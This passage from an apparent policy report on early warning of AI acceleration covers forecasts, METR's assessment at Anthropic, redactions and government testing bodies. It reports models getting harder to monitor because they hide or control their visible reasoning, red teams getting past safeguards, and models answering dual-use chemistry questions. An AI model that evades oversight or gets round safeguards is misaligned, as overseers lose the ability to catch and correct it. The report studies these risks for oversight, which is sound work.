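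Shifts in forecasters' predictions are also a poor early warning sign. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks predictions by named people, who moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. A ministry that cut its preparations in 2025 because the experts seemed less worried would have had to restore them within months.

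The spread of forecasts may be more useful than the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts of AI progress were low, but the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected at least 60% accuracy on a very hard programming test by 2030. An organisation that cares more about lead time than about avoiding false alarms should look at the quarter of forecasters who expect the fastest progress, particularly since past median forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve.

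### Speed, money and closeness

Think tanks can discuss subjects that governments find awkward. A ministry might cause a diplomatic row if it published a story in which China uses AI to attack Taiwan, but RAND can publish one without committing any government to a position. Think tanks can also recommend laws that no minister has agreed to support.

Only some think tanks deserve their reputation for slowness. A later RAND *Infinite Potential* report, on economic and social effects, came out in November 2026, about six months after its last game in May. But the Institute for Progress answered the employees' letter in about a month, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's views about a month after the survey closed.

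Bias from money and personal ties may be harder to correct. Think tanks have reasons not to offend AI companies, because they need them for interviews, data and sometimes recruits. Funders worried about AI safety could instead bias the work towards alarm. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a study of 26 games about losing control of AI, lists gifts made or recommended by Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also fund much other work on AI risk. Even if nobody changes a finding, officials will hear mostly about disaster if donors pay for many studies of it and few of AI progressing uneventfully.

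RAND replies, as it usually does, that it is independent of its donors, and adds that its research reports go through rigorous peer review. This is a good answer to the charge that funders alter results, but it doesn't address their influence over which subjects get studied.

Past forecasts give some evidence on whether worry about AI leads people to exaggerate its progress. Three-quarters of the people in Epoch AI's survey thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Yet they mostly predicted too little progress, the opposite of what we would expect if worry led to exaggeration. They did greatly overestimate public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest.

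This is reassuring about short-term claims that someone can check, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A think tank could be excellent at predicting next year's test scores and still badly overestimate or underestimate the chance of disaster.

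### What to ask for

Someone who commissions a think tank should ask for predictions that can turn out wrong. "There is a 60% chance that METR will report a time horizon of at least 108 hours by 31 July 2027" is more useful than "AI research may soon accelerate sharply". The prediction should also include a rule for judging it if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is one of the AI Futures Project's regular updates, which revise its forecast of when an "Automated Coder" will exist and explain what has changed. The group defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is hard to observe when an AI reaches that level, but readers can compare each forecast with the last.

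The commissioner can score the predictions later. A common method, the Brier score, is

score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while someone who had guessed 50% would have scored 0.25. One lucky guess proves little, so the think tank should make at least a dozen predictions a year. The commissioner should compare its average with that of a simple trend line, since the forecasters in 2022 couldn't beat one.

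The think tank should name whoever first measured each important figure. In the Institute for Progress report, this would have made it easy to see how much of the evidence came from Anthropic. The think tank should also list its funders and any company that gave it access. For urgent matters, the commissioner could ask for two pages within a week of a new measurement and the full report later.

The later review should cover mistakes in method as well as missed predictions. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the expert panel, pointed out an error in the framing of one survey question, and the institute revised its report. The contract should set the date of the review and require payment for it in advance, because the authors will be busy with other work by then.

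## Hiring analysts and letting evaluators inside the companies

Think tanks mostly work from published evidence, but frontier developers keep much of the useful information private. Someone who needs it can pay for new research, persuade a developer to let an evaluator in, or subscribe to a firm that has its own sources. The terms of each arrangement affect who hears a warning and how much of the evidence they see.

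| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the findings | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a government client | The government, or each side for its own part under a joint research agreement | Whoever the contract names; the government usually keeps at least a right to use them | The client, or the analyst with its permission |
| Agreed access to a developer | Donors, in the best-known cases; the developer provides access and computing credits | The evaluator owns its conclusions, and the developer keeps its data | The evaluator, once the developer has removed its secrets |
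| Research sold by subscription | Subscribers, such as investors and chip companies | The research firm | The research firm; subscribers usually can't pass it on |

These are typical terms, and a careful client can negotiate better ones.

### Work for a government

In November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the US State Department commissioned a study of the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on the subject. *Time* magazine reported in March 2024 that the contract was worth $250,000 and that the researchers had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Their report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), recommended making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. It included a disclaimer that the recommendations didn't reflect the government's views.

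Officials learned from the study what some insiders privately feared, which they couldn't have learned from any test. But the study took about 16 months, during which OpenAI released GPT-4. Readers couldn't check what unnamed employees had said, and the State Department didn't get a measurement that anyone could repeat the following year.

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that Scale developed it with the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement. US law lets an agency contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement, but not pay its partner. The government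 chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make something useful or something harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when models recognised a question as dual-use, they usually answered it. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

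Scale says it has kept the questions out of models' reach, so CAISSI should be able to use them on each new model and watch for a jump in scores. With 600 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about four points in either direction, so officials should ignore small rises. A rise from 67% to 80% would be a real improvement, though not proof that a novice could make a chemical weapon. Scale and CAISSI announced their partnership 20 months before this first test appeared, so a government that wants to measure a new danger should order the test well in advance.

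Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. This is sensible, particularly since Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

### Research sold by subscription

SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter and detailed models of the AI industry, and doesn't need permission from the companies it writes about. OpenAI declined to state GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. That July, SemiAnalysis gave its paying readers an estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, along with details of the training data and cost. Readers had no good way to check these figures, because OpenAI didn't confirm them and SemiAnalysis didn't name its sources. SemiAnalysis later estimated DeepSeek's spending on hardware.

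A developer can't redact this kind of research, which is a considerable advantage. But investors and chip companies mostly want to know about costs, supply and construction, so a firm that depends on them has little reason to find out whether a model can help someone make nerve gas. A ministry that subscribes should negotiate the right to share the findings with other agencies, since several agencies buying the same service would still have only one source.

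### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of agreed access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November.

According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, Anthropic gave METR the scores of unreleased models on internal tests, years of figures on training efficiency, and records of computing power, headcount and code. METR also saw how much the company spent on running AI agents, and read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers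 spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and commenting on its work. This must have helped, but it also made METR partly dependent on their understanding of the company.

To measure the pace of progress, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October.

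According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR could include newer, unreleased models. Zvi thinks these internal models make it untenable to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks someone could plausibly argue this from the public models alone.

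Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord still reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and after allowing for this Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Both readings can fit the same scores. For example, if models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year, but 5 of the 19 came from the jump, the underlying rate would be 14. Over the next six months, METR's rate would add 9.5 points and Ord's would add 7, compared with 5 at the old rate. A gap of 2.5 points would be hard to see in one or two new models, so the disagreement could last a while.

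METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other parts of the analysis, and that Anthropic had redacted everything except the test scores. He may well be right, but outsiders can't judge how strong the redacted parts are.

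Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess, which it says is very uncertain, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, compared with about 1.9 times with it.

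In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Both figures can be true. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls by about half.

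METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found no significant obstacle. Its view changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident in that conclusion. It doesn't know whether the acceleration extends to messy work that neither software nor a language model can easily grade.

### What Anthropic removed

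Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, the agreement let METR freely publish its broad conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

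METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

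This is a serious reason, but it could justify hiding almost anything useful about AI research. Anthropic also decided for itself how far to apply it, two weeks before selling shares to the public.

Much less of the evidence was redacted under METR's earlier agreements. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance.

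The difference probably arises because a company can describe what a finished model does without revealing much about how to build one, whereas explaining why its research has become faster would partly show others how to speed up theirs. If so, evaluators will be able to publish the least evidence about whether research is accelerating, which is where governments most need early warning.

### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

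Anthropic plans to monitor all of its internal AI development and make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches its threshold of doubled research speed. In an August 2026 risk report, it said progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez.

If that figure is right, Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its threshold. METR, which also saw a private version, concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company that reports on a threshold should publish its estimate and range, because "below the line" could mean 1.1 or 1.97.

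In May, METR had identified a related weakness in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Besides criticising the size and wording of a staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's November findings fit that possibility, since staff said AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant.

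On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it applied without endorsing METR's estimate. Rodriguez notes that the company said it was evaluating the implications but didn't say what it would do.

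All this outside scrutiny depended on an invitation from Anthropic. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over its governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

### Private facts or public evidence

An evaluator with inside access can publish a conclusion that depends on facts missing from its report, or restrict itself to evidence that readers can see. Shlegeris, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck, calls the first approach "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. An example is writing that things look fine without disclosing the private information behind that judgment. Reporting a model's score on a secret test doesn't count, because the evaluator has stated the score, even though readers have to take it on trust.

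In a table of real projects, he classes METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report as evidence-laundering, but not the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek or Redwood's review of OpenAI's training. He also recognises that evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that would become useless if developers trained on them, which is a problem for DualChem.

Anyone can check a verdict that uses only public evidence, and no company can block it. But public evidence can be months out of date. With only public evidence, an evaluator would have had a weaker case that Anthropic was accelerating, and critics could have dismissed the change as a single jump. For early warning, publishing a verdict based on private facts is usually better than waiting for those facts to become public.

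The evaluator should also state what it would conclude from the public evidence alone. For Anthropic, METR could say that progress was 1.7 times as fast according to the company's published estimate, 1.9 times with the newest internal models included, and about twice as fast in METR's own judgement after seeing everything. Readers who don't trust METR could then use the first figure instead of the last.

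Buck also separates producing facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing what the facts imply. He thinks these need different skills and that the same organisation needn't do both. A funder could therefore pay one group to test a company's security and another to assess the overall danger. He warns that assessments of current risk may find little of consequence until shortly before the risk becomes severe. Judging whether a company is prepared for later risks avoids this problem but requires disputed assumptions about the future.

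A commenter on his notes compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. The comparison fits METR only partly, because METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses them even from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, so no company could threaten it by withholding a fee.

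A company could still withhold access and the free use of its models, and METR's most distinctive work depends on both. Buck replied to the commenter that Redwood would regret losing its official relationships with developers but could easily survive without them. To survive such a loss, an early-warning body needs enough work that doesn't depend on any one developer.

### When a company refuses access

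Evaluators also have to decide how to rate companies that won't cooperate. If they use their best guess, a company that knows it is doing worse than evaluators expect will refuse to cooperate. If they give a bad mark, the company can tell its staff and the public that the evaluator doesn't know what it's talking about. For example, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor rating for security because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible, according to Buck.

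The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a refusal is evidence of risk. Suppose four companies have true risk levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the worst. If an evaluator gives every silent company the average score, 2.5, companies 1 and 2 will cooperate and companies 3 and 4 will refuse. The true average of the silent companies is then 3.5, which becomes the evaluator's best estimate for each of them. Company 3 now does better by cooperating, so only company 4 stays silent.

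Real companies have other reasons to refuse, including staff time and the fear of leaks, so a refusal is weaker evidence than in this example. An evaluator should raise its risk estimate somewhat after an unexplained refusal, and less after one with a good explanation. Publishing the risk estimate and the quality of access as separate marks would let readers see how much the refusal had counted.

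### What staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to employees, sometimes outside scheduled interviews. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

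The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to give away, so OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint. But other employees can't tell exactly what the three did wrong, if anything, so the safest course for them is to tell evaluators less.

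Formal cooperation didn't stop. On 22 October METR published the results of three weeks of testing that one of its employees and someone from Redwood had done inside OpenAI. Informal contact, such as a researcher mentioning that a training run has gone surprisingly well, is more likely to suffer. A monitor that relies on such conversations should expect to hear less after an episode like this, and shouldn't assume that silence means nothing is happening.

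### Terms that protect early warning

Evaluators have the most bargaining power before they start, when the company still wants the credibility of an outside review. These terms are worth asking for:

- *Publication rights.* The evaluator may publish its conclusions without the company's approval, as METR could at Anthropic. It may also name its funders from the start, which Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI over FrontierMath didn't allow.
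- *A cap on review time.* The company has, for example, ten working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. METR's Anthropic assessment came out a week after the work ended, so a quick review is possible. A slow one could use up most of a warning's lead time.
- *Marked redactions.* The report shows where text is missing and why, and whether it affected the conclusions. In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and their importance to the conclusions. Other evaluators could use the same criteria.
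- *A record of refusals.* The evaluator may list what it asked for and didn't get. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a search that found nothing from one that the company prevented.
- *Protected conversations.* The company names the staff who may talk to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss, and promises not to punish anyone for honest answers within those limits.
- *Agreed security.* METR tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, and they use codenames. Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The contract should say how serious a breach must be before the company may end access.
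- *A route to government.* The evaluator may give the unredacted report to a named official, and may report an urgent danger immediately. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises an earlier METR proposal along these lines, under which companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. For the Anthropic assessment, Zvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A recipient named in the contract would get the report much sooner.

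These terms would matter even more for permanent access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea of giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to NDTV. Permanent evaluators could notice a change within weeks, whereas METR learned during its visit to Anthropic of one that had begun about a year earlier. But after a year of working alongside the same people, evaluators might find it harder to criticise them in public. Rotating the evaluators every six months or so would reduce this risk, but new people would need training each time.

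## Monitoring by government institutes and intelligence agencies

METR could examine Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic invited it. A government could in principle require access, and it can also spy on foreign developers that would never admit outsiders. So far the British and American testing institutes have relied on voluntary access, much as METR does. The EU has the strongest law, but it waited months to test one of the most important models of 2026.

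### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had roughly 100 staff in May and £360 million in government backing. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

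AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no regulatory power, so it can't make a company submit a model or delay a release. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that in July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished AISI's parent department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out making it a legal requirement.

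In return for access, AISI's red team, the staff who attack models to find their weaknesses, tells each developer how it got past the safeguards so that the developer can fix them. The team took about six hours to get past those on OpenAI's newest chatbot. But AISI doesn't learn how companies train their models, according to The New York Times. It can therefore measure a finished model but has little direct evidence about the next one.

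The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of testing, and plans to publish it regularly. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The report isn't meant to make policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies, and its staff say they can't publish the full scope of their methods and objectives.

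AISI's work on oversight is its clearest example of early warning. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how this might happen. AISI then tracked the properties that make an AI agent "monitorable", meaning that people or software can catch it doing something undesirable. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026), models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

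AISI identified the danger before it had the measurements, so it could not have picked indicators to fit the results. The May publication was the equivalent of a National Weather Service watch, and the December publication was the equivalent of a warning. The weakness is that the measurements depend on developers submitting models for testing before release. If a developer stops doing so, the trend may appear to change only because the sample has changed.

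### The US testing centre

The American equivalent of AISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, because the administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". It has always been part of the standards agency NIST.

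CAISSI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models with the safeguards removed. Testing without safeguards matters for early warning because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to help, and a thief or a clever user could later get past the refusals.

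CAISSI also tests Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and assessed GLM-5.2 after the company Z.ai released it in June. Both models are open-weight, so CAISSI could test them without permission. It therefore scores 2 for countries covered on the scale given earlier, although it gets access to Chinese models only once they are public.

CAISI is small and its future is insecure. The New York Times put its funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI's £360 million (about $480 million) covers an unstated period, but even spread over ten years it would be almost five times as much a year. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so its name, duties and existence are largely up to the administration of the day. Collin Burns lost the job of director after four days.

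CAISI tests models, but it must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This second duty is in tension with early warning, because an alarming test result for an American model would be a good argument for such regulation. There is no public evidence that CAISI has held back a result for this reason, but a government designing a new institute should give the two jobs to different bodies.

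### The June 2026 order and memorandum

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI and security, EO 14409, and a memorandum for the national security agencies, NSPM-11. Together they gave much of the work to agencies other than CAISSI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from an organisation that places technical experts in government, and Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe how the order is supposed to work:

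1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cyber-defence agency CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how well models attack and defend software. NIST is only consulted.
2. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to covered models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners".
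4. The trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can prepare.
5. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs to distribute first.

The Treasury is an odd choice for this, and six months earlier it had very little to do with AI policy. Its involvement began when Anthropic announced Mythos in April and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day. Still, the clearinghouse is the best part of the plan. The UN's definition of early warning requires readiness to respond, and a body that can get software repaired provides some of that readiness. Few of the monitors discussed so far have a similar ability.

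The plan covers only cyber abilities. A model that could design a dangerous virus or run a research programme wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from a release. At the current rate measured by METR, the time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so the government would see a model close in ability to the newest released one. The developer's own staff may have used that model for months. A ministry that needs six months to respond would be five months short.

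Outsiders can't check most of the details. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published it as of 10 September. It is unclear how the NSA can decide that a model is covered before it has access to the model. Perhaps developers run part of the test themselves or share more than the order asks for.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, since none are public. Adding another assessor would take time, and the window is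 only 30 days. Having the centres check the benchmark in advance, instead of every result, would avoid most of the delay.

OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. A company may share more with a standards body than with the NSA, whose director also commands the military's cyber forces. But the NSA has far more people who can judge whether an attack would work against a real target.

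### Watching foreign AI

Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, leads in deciding what to collect and analyse about AI abroad, including rivals' models, how rivals use them, and foreign policies that could threaten American security. The State Department is to help write a strategy for working with allies on these threats, including sharing findings "as appropriate", according to Horizon's summary.

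An observatory can count Chinese chips and CAISI can test a Chinese model after its release, but only intelligence agencies might find out what models a Chinese company is using internally, by intercepting messages or recruiting someone who works there. Their assessments can also be badly wrong, as they were about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. A stolen document about a model is much harder to evaluate than the model itself, and outsiders will rarely learn how accurate the assessments were.

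The NSA also has a reason to keep some discoveries quiet. It defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a software flaw found by AI can be useful for both. Officials could want to use such a flaw before a warning helped everyone repair it, as the players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise did. A government that relies on the NSA for early warning should have someone outside the agency review any decision to delay a warning.

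### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models since August 2026. The law requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and those that don't can face large fines or bans. In October 2026 the office had about 125 staff, and the EU had sent companies over 30 requests for information on subjects including copyright, cybersecurity and safety, according to The New Indian Express. These requests can lead to investigations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said companies had already handed over information, but he wouldn't describe it.

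The EU's legal powers didn't get it early access to Mythos. After American export control orders, the EU took months to test the model, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again. AISI has no legal powers, but it was the only non-American government body to get Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April, and it published its findings six days later.

There is also a dispute about when the law starts to apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing and development. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even if he is right, this power helps mainly after something has gone wrong. A model that quietly becomes very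 good at AI research inside a company in California might not meet his condition.

The EU office should therefore use its information requests for early warning as well as enforcement. Every quarter, it could ask each developer for its internal models' best scores and the date staff began using each model. A company might refuse or challenge the request in court.

### Five arrangements compared

| Body | Access | Scope | Legal power | Secrecy | Speed |
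|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unreleased models, if developers agree; little on training | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, oversight | None | Publishes trends and some test results; keeps much private | Six days from the announcement of Mythos to published findings |
| CAISSI | Unreleased models under voluntary agreements; any open-weight model | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; American and foreign models | None over developers | Evaluations are unclassified, but not all are public | Tests some American models before release, Chinese ones after |
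| NSA, under the June order | Models from developers that take part | Cyber only | Decides which models are covered; can't force developers to take part | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished | Up to 30 days before first release |
| US intelligence agencies, on foreign AI | Whatever they can collect | Foreign models, uses and policies | Can spy, but not regulate | Nearly everything | Possibly before release; outsiders can't tell |
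| EU AI Office | Information it can demand; models when it can get them | General-purpose models, from copyright to safety | Fines and bans | Companies' replies stay private | Months for Mythos |

In this table, bodies with more legal power don't tend to get earlier access. The country where a developer is based seems to matter more. In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, a power held by the Commerce Department rather than any of the testers. European law can punish a company for withholding information, but not easily when the company is obeying an American order.

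### Warning the government and warning the public

A public body can give an early warning that most people never hear. Suppose an institute tests a model on 1 March and tells ministers on 5 March that the model can break into hospital networks. The company releases the model on 1 April, and the institute publishes its findings on 1 June. Ministers have 27 days' warning before the release, but hospital security staff learn of the danger two months after it, unless somebody tells them privately.

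Some delay in telling the public is reasonable, because announcing on 5 March which hospital systems were weak would mostly help attackers. But the reason for secrecy weakens once the hospitals have fixed the weaknesses or criminals have the model. An institute should therefore record when it told the government and when it told the public about each finding, and set a date for reviewing anything it keeps secret.

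On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI systems that build better AI systems. His office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

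Much of the letter's evidence came from the developers, according to Inc. Russia's summary. This included Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI-led research, public since September, and OpenAI's estimate that its average researcher now manages almost six working days' worth of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. AISI's own tests support the letter's claims about weak safeguards and oversight. But the letter shouldn't count as a second source on the pace of AI research alongside the companies' reports.

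De Zoete and Burnikell also told the Prime Minister that governments may learn of new abilities late because developers use models internally before release. This is notable because AISI has some of the best access of any government body. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, including one on openness about automated research.

Intelligence agencies can also warn the public, but they usually leave out the evidence. On 2 December 2026 the NSA stated that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the agency didn't specify the discoveries and, in a joint statement with other American officials, described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. A bank can respond by bringing forward its plans for new encryption, but it can't tell whether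 it has six months or six years. Even a rough range of dates would have made the warning much more useful.

Governments may also publicise access selectively. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan answered that the government gives no running commentary on such tests. Yet in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been given Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If ministers mention access only when they have it, their silence about a model suggests that AISI did not get access, but nobody can be sure. A public list of the models AISI tested before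 release, with dates, would be better.

### How access disappears

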